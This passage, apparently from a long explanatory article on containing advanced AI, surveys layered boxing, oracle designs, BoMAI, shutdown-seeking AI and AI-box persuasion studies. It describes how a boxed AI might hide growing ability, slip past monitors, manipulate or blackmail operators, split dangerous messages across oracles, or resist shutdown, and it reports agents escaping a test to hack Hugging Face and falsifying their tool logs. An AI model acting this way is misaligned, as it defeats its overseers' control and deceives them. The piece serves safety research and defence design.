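Turchin relies most on stopping problems early. He argues that a boxed AI of roughly human ability would find it hard to become more capable and hide the fact at the same time. For example, building a model of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power, which its operators could see. He also thinks there may be a moment, perhaps as short as a millisecond, when an AI has decided to deceive its operators but hasn't yet begun to hide its thoughts. A monitor could catch it then if people could read the AI's reasoning, but Turchin noted in 2021 that the inner workings of most neural networks were opaque.

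The outermost level of containment is the weakest. Turchin suggests, among other things, starting a second AI to stop the first, but he gives this a small chance of working. Vermeer concluded in another RAND paper that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Turchin also points out that radioactive contamination thins out with distance and time, while an escaped AI could gain resources and grow.

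None of the four levels is designed to catch harm caused by an answer that seems acceptable. Turchin takes an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes a toothpaste recipe because it has calculated that the new one will reduce human fertility and so ease ecological problems. The AI doesn't need to escape to do this, because people use the toothpaste they asked for.

### When layers fail together

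Layered defences look strong because their failure rates multiply. In Turchin's illustration, four independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000 (0.1<sup>4</sup>). The same arithmetic makes even very poor safeguards look strong if there are enough of them. Thirty measures that each fail nine times in ten would all fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.042).

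This holds only if one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drug laboratory has three layers (a sandbox, a network barrier and an automatic monitor) and that each fails in one test in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one test in 1,000.

Now suppose the same administrator sets up all three, and in one test in 100 makes a mistake that disables them all. Each layer still fails in one test in ten overall, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would see no difference. But all three now fail together in about 1.1% of tests, nearly eleven times as often. The laboratory might add a fourth layer, which also fails one time in ten and which the same administrator also sets up:

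| Invented example | All layers fail in a given test | All layers fail at least once in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Four independent layers | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 1.1% | 66% |
| Four layers with a shared weakness | 1.0% | 64% |

The fourth layer makes the independent system ten times safer but hardly improves the other one. The laboratory with the other system would do better to have a second person check the administrator's work. Babcock and colleagues similarly wanted different types of barriers, because techniques of the same type tend to have the same weaknesses.

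The AI may be the most important weakness the layers share. Turchin reports that Yudkowsky objects to multiplying many small probabilities in this way, and Turchin explains the objection by the agent's power. A sufficiently capable agent can get through every stage or find a route around them all. The failure rates a laboratory measured on last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's, at every layer at once.

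Turchin accepts that a box will fail eventually and proposes using powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each question to an AI carries a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, a laboratory can ask 1,000 questions and still have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. That limit suits an AI that answers occasional questions, like the drug laboratory's, but it suits agents badly. The agent that broke into Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and if every action carried the same risk, a single run could exceed the limit.

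His system is meant to stop a roughly human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence, and he doesn't think it would hold one. He guesses that an AI equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and controllable, and that one above the level of 1,000 people could break most of the defences he lists. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet. The full system might cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and a laboratory that trusted it might attempt riskier experiments, which he compares to motorcyclists riding faster in helmets.

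### AI as an ordinary security problem

Several specialists blamed the break-in at Hugging Face more on missing precautions than on an unstoppable AI. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have air-gapped its test, though he said he didn't know the details of the set-up. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was not particularly well sandboxed or monitored. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident completely, and that describing the agents as autonomous lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

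In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar recommends keeping the log somewhere the agents can't write to, because they had produced false records of the tools they used. Babcock and colleagues had asked for the same protection ten years earlier.

If these critics are right, the incident is little evidence about whether a well-built box would hold, because OpenAI hadn't built one. But it gives some reason to doubt that developers will build good boxes even when they know how. In *Fragments* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory and concludes that the companies don't have sufficient controls.

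Better engineering also wouldn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, even if the models had no malicious goals. A developer with a perfect sandbox would still want to know whether its model behaves this way, and a secure sandbox is the safest place to find out.

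Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, is more concerned with what the agent in the incident could do once it was online than with isolating agents more tightly. Internet protocols can check who is connecting, but they can't easily check whether an agent is acting within the authority its operator gave it. He wants to add that kind of check and keep the internet open. This would strengthen the outermost level of Turchin's scheme and help against agents from any developer, including careless ones.

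In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a broader case for treating AI like other technologies rather than as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they don't mean that AI will change little. According to a summary of the essay, the controls they have in mind, which are familiar from other engineering, include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it misbehaves. They also include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. In slides about the essay, Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AIs should do and controlling them.

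Their argument rests partly on a distinction between capability and power. People owe their power more to tools than to intelligence, and an AI likewise needs access to tools and resources before it can change much. The drug laboratory's model may be a brilliant chemist, but it has very little power without a network connection, money or equipment. Least privilege would keep it that way. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the model still has a channel to the outside world through Alice.

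That disagreement is sharpest over superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, quotes them as saying that they view "superintelligent" AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and that their account of how people and AIs will divide work doesn't apply to it. Anyone who finds the concept coherent, and expects someone to build such an AI, will need a different argument that people could control it.

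## Designs that restrict what a tested AI can say and when it is read

Barriers around a computer don't make an answer safe for the staff who asked for it and intend to use it. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the answers safer by restricting them or by removing the AI's reasons for misusing them. Most of their designs are for oracles, which are AIs confined to answering questions.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A shorter paper on the same subject, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a reason to prefer an oracle to an AI that acts freely. People with opposing politics would never agree on what a free AI should value, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

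### Oracles limited to short answers

One precaution in the shorter paper is to let the oracle reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Limited to these answers, it would need much longer to persuade anyone to do anything.

Each yes-or-no answer an oracle gives doubles the number of messages it could send. Five answers allow 32 possible messages, ten allow 1,024 and twenty allow 1,048,576. If the oracle may also say "undetermined", twenty answers allow about 3.5 billion (3<sup>20</sup>). A probability given to three figures has about 1,000 possible values, so one such answer gives the oracle about as much choice as ten yes-or-no answers, though the staff might then need fewer follow-up questions.

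These numbers are counts of messages, and the harm a message can do depends on how people use it. Suppose the chemists in the drug laboratory ask whether to retest each of twenty old compounds. They can consider each decision separately, so they have only 40 outcomes to think about. If they instead ask which of twenty chemical groups to attach to a single new molecule, the oracle still gives twenty yes-or-no answers, but together these select one of 1,048,576 molecules, most of which nobody has looked at. The risk is still small if the chemists only draw the molecule, but much larger if they give it to patients.

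*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a design along these lines, called a low-bandwidth oracle. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible output would lead people to release it. The oracle's keepers therefore restrict it to a list of answers that they believe contains no such output. For example, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless.

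Using two oracles can bring the same problem back. Suppose the staff trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half by itself, reward the first oracle and end its run before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a ten-bit message designed to get both released, and nobody has judged a message of that length safe.

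The drug laboratory's chemists could list 32 compounds they were willing to test anyway and have a low-bandwidth oracle name one. At worst, it would name the least promising. To judge its advice, they could adapt a suggestion that Armstrong and O'Rourke make for funding research. They would test the oracle's choice alongside a compound picked at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. But the oracle could never propose a molecule the chemists hadn't thought of, and such proposals are the main reason to use a model that outperforms them.

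The laboratory could ask more questions if it checked only a random sample of the answers. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the staff should ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time, and choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them all. Sampling is a good way to measure how often an oracle errs. If 1% of the answers were wrong, 1,000 random checks would almost certainly find at least one error (the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about one in 23,000). But an oracle that needed to lie only once would probably not be caught. If it doctored one answer in a million, 1,000 checks would have only a 0.1% chance of finding that answer.

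The main weakness of short answers is that nobody knows how short a message must be to be harmless. A short prediction can also make itself come true. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it because of the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions that invite such predictions the worst ones to ask, because the oracle is then deciding the outcome more than predicting it.

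### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It works as follows:

1. The staff ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes down its answer. With some small probability, the system then hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
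3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o), where F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, and I<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest forecast. A common choice is S = −(F − o)², which penalises the oracle by the square of its error.

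Suppose that, if nobody reads the forecast, the company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. A forecast of 6 will be wrong by 2, for a score of −4. A forecast of 8 scores either 0 or −16, which averages −8. If the system erases one answer in 100, the expected rewards are −0.04 and −0.08, so the oracle still does best by answering 6. It gains nothing from a message that would persuade readers to release it, because its reward depends only on answers that nobody reads and is fixed at zero before anybody reads the others. However, the oracle must have no influence over which answers the system erases, because under this scoring rule its expected reward would be higher if none were erased.

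Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network, which had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. They made published forecasts partly self-fulfilling by setting a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

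An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have said 10.5, because the company would then have earned 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Publishing this forecast would have raised the profit by 75%, making the forecast exactly right. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, especially when an oracle has a lot of freedom in phrasing its answers. The paper also proposes a variant of the counterfactual oracle in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

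The drawback of removing the incentive to manipulate is that the forecast describes a world where nobody read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that this is the wrong world to forecast whenever the outcome depends on what the reader believes. It proposes asking instead for a forecast that stays correct after people have read it, but several different forecasts may meet that condition. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas a prediction that the bank will survive may keep it open. Both forecasts would be correct, and the oracle would influence events by choosing between them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tries to remove that influence by making predictors compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense.

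The objection matters less when people want a warning. If the drug laboratory asks how many patients a compound would harm, it wants to know how many would be harmed if nobody acted on the answer, so that it can prevent the harm.

Scoring is a bigger difficulty for the laboratory. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. That is feasible if the chemists choose the compound and the oracle only forecasts the trial's result. But if the oracle designs the molecule, somebody has to make and test it to score the design, so even an "erased" answer affects the world. The counterfactual oracle therefore suits forecasts much better than inventions. After an erasure, the staff also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they will ask, and would then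 forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

The design also assumes that the oracle wants the reward its makers defined. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which developers try to teach an AI a safe goal and it learns a different, unsafe one. If an oracle came out of training wanting to influence people, withholding reward for doing so might not stop it, but a list of permitted answers would still limit what it could say.

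### Sealing the AI in with its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that also relies on the AI's incentives but lets somebody read the answer and respond. The AI, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the session, called an episode, ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

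BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then that reward is fixed. It therefore has no reason to seek power in the outside world, which is what the researchers mean by "unambitious". The operator still leaves with the answer, so the design keeps a channel to the outside world but tries to remove the AI's motive for misusing it.

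However, the rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. The AI has to work out what determines its reward, and it might conclude that the stored number is what counts. It would then have a reason to care about events outside. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience can't show whether this conclusion is right, because it would have received the same rewards either way.

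Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour hypotheses that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial probability by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a hypothesis that needs ten more units starts out 1,024 times less likely. If a hypothesis says that outside events affect the reward, simulating it requires tracking the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory and start out less likely.

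The researchers prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes but less often over time. They also prove that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

The theorem shows that the AI eventually becomes unambitious, but not when. This is a serious limitation for a laboratory that plans to run one test and delete the model, because that test happens at the very beginning. For that period, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the AI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

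The proof also needs two large assumptions. The first is that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the AI considers. This requires so many hypotheses, and so much computation to simulate them, that the researchers call BoMAI "wildly intractable". The second is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true description.

As preliminary evidence for the memory assumption, the researchers compared neural networks that had done well on ten simulated control tasks. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks. Networks needed a layer of 8 units to control a pendulum described by 3 numbers, and 400 units for a two-legged walker described by 24. But a harder version of the walking task, with the same 24 numbers, needed 1,600 units, so the number of numbers describing a task wasn't the only factor. A more direct test would compare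 one environment with a larger one that contains it, but the researchers found no such data.

BoMAI and the room designed for it exist only on paper. The operator would sit in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, and type by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rose, the system would erase the computer's memory and blow up the structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining, and think a large company could afford to build the room.

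Even a perfect room wouldn't ensure a good answer. The operator has to reward the AI before anybody has made the molecule it proposes, so the AI gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right. The laboratory can't wait for trial results before giving the reward, because the AI would then have a reason to influence the trial. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive its operator, but they don't consider this dangerous. If a solution proved faulty, the staff could learn from it and ask the AI for the best argument against the next proposal.

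That is easier to accept for an essay than for a medicine, where a patient may be the one who discovers the fault. Still, an unambitious AI would have no reason to prefer a poisonous molecule to a useless one, so its bad designs would be ordinary mistakes, which trials catch more reliably than they catch sabotage.

The researchers take blackmail more seriously. The AI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the AI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can leave the room and do nothing. This would work, but the laboratory would lose whatever it had hoped to learn from that episode.

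Two later variants aim for answers that are correct as well as convincing. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), two AIs share the sealed room and debate a yes-or-no question. One is rewarded if the operator decides on "yes" and the other if the decision is "no", and both lose if the door opens early. The debate is meant to make false arguments harder to make, because an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in them. The other variant scores the AI on how well it helps the operator predict real events.

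### Reading the work after the AI has stopped

A simpler proposal is to seal the AI in completely, let it work, shut it down and only then read what it wrote. The AI could not argue with its readers or adjust its story to their reactions. The counterfactual oracle uses the same order of events, but its occasional erasures give it a reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that an oracle without these erasures, which always shuts down before anyone reads its answer, would be safe but totally useless because it would have no incentive to be helpful.

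Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, doubts that it would be safe to test an AI in a sandbox and then shut it down. The AI might write something designed to trick people into switching it back on outside the sandbox. Conitzer suggests that it might plan for a time after its shutdown because it thought there was some chance of people looking at its work before they shut it down.

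Even a small chance that an early look would lead to its release could give the AI a reason to manipulate. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI values its release 1,000 times as much as the satisfaction of doing honest work. If it thinks an early look has a 1% chance of leading to its release, manipulation is worth ten times as much to it as honesty. A strict rule against looking early would help only if the AI believed that the staff would follow it. An AI that cares about events after its own shutdown wouldn't need an early look. Bostrom's example is an AI that malfunctions to influence how its makers build its successor.

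The laboratory could delete every copy of the weights before anyone read the work. Nobody could then reactivate that AI, but people could still follow its instructions. The chemists would also be unable to ask it why it chose the molecule.

### An AI that wants to shut down

Conitzer's main proposal addresses a different problem, which is that an AI may not let anybody shut it down. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If developers test an AI for dangerous abilities and plan to switch it off if they find any, it might use those abilities to stop them. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the primary goal of shutting down and the secondary goal of doing useful work while it can't shut down.

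Goldstein and Robinson had already proposed an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. To get useful work from it, developers would put obstacles in its way and remove them in exchange for completed tasks. If they were worried about hacking, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The AI would then have to complete tasks to reach the button, unless it acquired that skill, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off.

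Conitzer's version has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, which is deliberately weak so that any AI approaching a dangerous level of ability can get out. A simple, reliable shutdown button is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it. The AI can still exchange text with people and might learn to manipulate them, so the builders provide puzzles that test how well it understands other minds. Solving them opens the inner sandbox. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a person, so that the AI reaches the button first.

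Goldstein and Robinson call such an arrangement a tripwire. This AI would want to set it off, whereas an ordinary AI with something to hide would try to avoid it. The staff would learn that their model had acquired a dangerous ability without having to see it used on anyone.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. For every dangerous combination of abilities:

- some lower level of ability is enough to get out of the inner sandbox;
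- developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a more powerful one;
- that AI immediately gets out and presses the button;
- the developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four conditions hold, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will already have switched itself off and its makers will have stopped. Conitzer acknowledges that the assumptions are strong. The builders would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities could not jump from harmless to dangerous between tests.

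The last condition depends on the developers' restraint. After a shutdown, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on for more work. Conitzer worries that competing developers would repeat this with riskier and riskier systems. An AI might also work well for years, leading people to depend on it, and then reach the button. To reduce this risk, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

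An AI could also pursue shutdown in ways nobody wants. It might cause a catastrophe that destroyed it along with everything else, or create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. If it had been trained to complete every objective it received, it might delay shutdown until it finished its secondary task, possibly making major changes to the world in the process.

Another objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that an AI that wants to shut down will manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could switch off such an AI, adjust its environment and try again. Developers could also respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which would leave the AI too little computing power to keep manipulating people but would not quite give it what it wanted. This reply is reasonable for their example of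 misbehaviour, a stream of disturbing pictures, but much weaker if the AI's quickest way to get people's attention is to hurt somebody.

For the drug laboratory, the hardest part would be building the inner sandbox. The staff could set puzzles about hacking or manipulation, since they don't need their model to be good at either. But they also fear a molecule with a flaw that no trial will detect, and designing one takes much the same chemistry knowledge as designing a good drug. If solving a chemistry puzzle opened the inner sandbox, the most useful models would switch themselves off before producing anything. Without such a puzzle, the tripwire might not detect the ability that worries the chemists most.

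Neither Conitzer nor Goldstein and Robinson report an experiment, so shutdown-seeking AI is still only a proposal. Conitzer thinks that a straightforward version built on today's language models might waste all its time looking for ways to shut down, but that better design should prevent this. Other researchers are working with existing models on the more modest aim of AIs that don't resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites April 2026 work by Cullen and colleagues, who pursued that aim with both reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

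## Whether an AI can get its way through conversation alone

A rule against reading early, a sealed room or a list of permitted answers works only if the staff keep it in place. An AI that can't break through any barrier might still talk somebody into removing one. Much of the early argument about this drew on a 2002 role-playing game. In 2026, two research teams published measurements of how well real AI systems persuade people.

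### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky proposed the game to people who said they could always refuse to let an AI out. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether the AI leaves its box. They type to each other in a private chat for an agreed time, usually at least two hours, and the AI player loses if the gatekeeper hasn't agreed to release the AI by the end.

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell and promised him $10 for holding out. In July he played David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games for larger stakes. He won one, against a gatekeeper who had set out to be indifferent to the money, and lost the other two. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, he recalls a $20 game in which the gatekeeper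 staked the money, whereas in 2002 Yudkowsky had. He says he won it without any clever trick.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking, can't ask friends for advice and can't destroy the AI for asking to be released. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it is providing one, and both players treat the cure as real. The AI player also makes up the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, whereas tests in a real laboratory could show that the cure didn't work.

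Under another rule, the AI player doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept plans for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. The game therefore tests whether someone will knowingly let the AI out, and leaves out cases like that of Alice, who follows an AI's instructions because that is her job.

Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games. According to Bloom and Multicore, gatekeepers released both Corwin and Yudkowsky on many occasions, but not all. Corwin approached his opponents and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. Later players have had mixed results. Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders as gatekeepers and lost to both. One of those games had $750 at stake and lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of releasing the AI.

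### What the games can show

Even with a random sample of opponents, Yudkowsky's record of three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But his policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to box advanced AIs and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Such people might be unusually stubborn, or unusually willing to follow a long argument about AI.

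The transcripts might show whether a gatekeeper gave way to something that would work in a laboratory or only in a game, but the rules forbid either player to reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Money seems to have mattered, since Yudkowsky's two losses and both of Tuxedage's came when the gatekeeper had a substantial sum at stake. An operator who released a real AI would risk a job and, if the warnings are right, a great deal more, so games with little money at stake may make people look easier to persuade than they would be at work. But a bet also gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after the AI has won the argument, and a real operator might have no such reason. A real AI could also keep some of the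 promises that a role-player can only pretend to make.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* is sceptical of the results because prison guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even those more intelligent than themselves. But prison guards also have colleagues, supervisors and usually more than one locked door, all of which the game's rules remove. The rarity of such releases is therefore better evidence that good procedures work than that individual guards can resist persuasion.

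People who take the games seriously rightly point out that the gatekeeper only has to hold out for a couple of hours rather than a whole career, and that the person playing the AI isn't a superintelligence. The games show that people who feel certain they would refuse can be wrong, but can't show how often an AI would succeed.

### How well current systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with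 an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, whose job is to win support and donations through conversation.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Points by which the AI did better |
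|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could easily have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

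The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it down. Without a limit, it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly. Held to about 55 words every 92 seconds, roughly a debater's pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. A laboratory could easily impose the same limit on a contained AI. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a very good human persuader, and such people do change others' minds.

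The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers resurveyed participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

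Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views without their noticing. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some people in this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

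The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure combining three questions found a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. But the lack of opportunities doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many were no more persuaded than the rest. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion, and they had told the chatbot to be restrained.

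A contained AI would be in a different position. The drug laboratory's chemists consult their model about molecules, so it already has a chance to influence which one they choose. A request for an internet connection would be much more conspicuous.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Neither team studied anyone whose job was to refuse. Survey participants lost nothing by moving a slider, and the donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus. An operator who breaks a containment rule may lose a job, has probably been taught why the rule exists, and knows that the other party is an AI that might try to get out. These differences make the operator harder to persuade than the people in these experiments.

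Averages are also a poor guide to a single decision. An AI could shift a thousand operators by 13 points on a sympathy scale without any of them opening the box, if they all started far from doing so. Or it could persuade one operator and leave the other 999 unmoved, which would hardly change the average but would be enough to get it out. The closest measure of a decision in the opinion experiments is how many people changed sides. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Even this comparison is limited, because the participants had not promised anyone that they would hold their position.

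Other differences favour the AI. An operator may talk to it every day for months and come to rely on it, whereas the participants in the opinion experiments talked to strangers. Changes in opinion fade over time, but a release takes only a moment and may be impossible to reverse. The AI can also try again in every conversation, so even a small risk in each one adds up.

The experiments also used models that were far from superintelligent, so they are good evidence that an AI can out-argue trained people by text without being superhuman at everything. They can't show how much more persuasive an AI could be, or whether some people would refuse no matter what anyone said.

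### Requiring several people to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might try to get around security through the people who run it. They hypothesise that persuasion is not certain to work, and that an AI that relies on it risks detection. They propose making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by splitting a secret, such as a password, so that nobody can use it alone.

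The covert-persuasion experiment gives some support to their point about detection. The covert chatbot barely persuaded its users, who were only slightly more likely than others to think it was trying to. The open chatbot did persuade people, but they rated it as far more intent on persuading them.

However, the people in the open conversation noticed what the chatbot was doing and changed their minds anyway. Noticing protects a laboratory only if someone then ends the conversation or reports it. People also notice attempts to persuade more easily than they notice falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants thought the partner had made things up. A laboratory could have someone outside the conversation read the logs and check the claims, which would be slow but would not depend on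 the operator's impression.

Adding operators makes a laboratory safer only if more of them must approve a release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a one-in-20 chance of persuading any given operator to release it, and that operators decide independently. If three operators must all agree, its chance falls to one in 8,000. If any one of the three can release it alone, its chance rises to about 14%.

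The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes the RAND report as concluding that a chain of people can reduce an AI's prospects to "a vanishingly small chance of success". It calls this one of the stronger parts of the report but expresses uncertainty about whether it is true. The calculation has the same weakness as the one for layered barriers, since three people with the same training may all find the same argument convincing. The first person convinced may also argue the AI's case to the other two, who have less reason to distrust a colleague than the AI. A laboratory could reduce these risks by having each person decide alone, with different information, and by making it easy to report an approach from the AI.

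Joint approval also works much better for controlling access than for judging whether a molecule is safe, because three chemists who all want a cure may approve it without breaking any rule.

### A more direct experiment

In a better test, a laboratory would employ operators for several weeks, have them rely on an AI for real work, and give them a firm rule never to press a certain switch. The switch would do nothing, but pressing it would affect their pay. The operators would agree beforehand to be tested at unannounced times, as office workers do with fake phishing emails. Researchers would instruct the AI to try to get the switch pressed in only some of the runs. The other runs would show how often operators break the rule anyway, out of haste or boredom. Researchers could also put human persuaders in the AI's place and compare the results.

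Researchers would need to count reports as well as breaches, and compare operators who can act alone with pairs who must agree. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant of his AI-box game, including one in which the AI can talk to each member in secret and any member can tell the others. He left the idea for other people to try.

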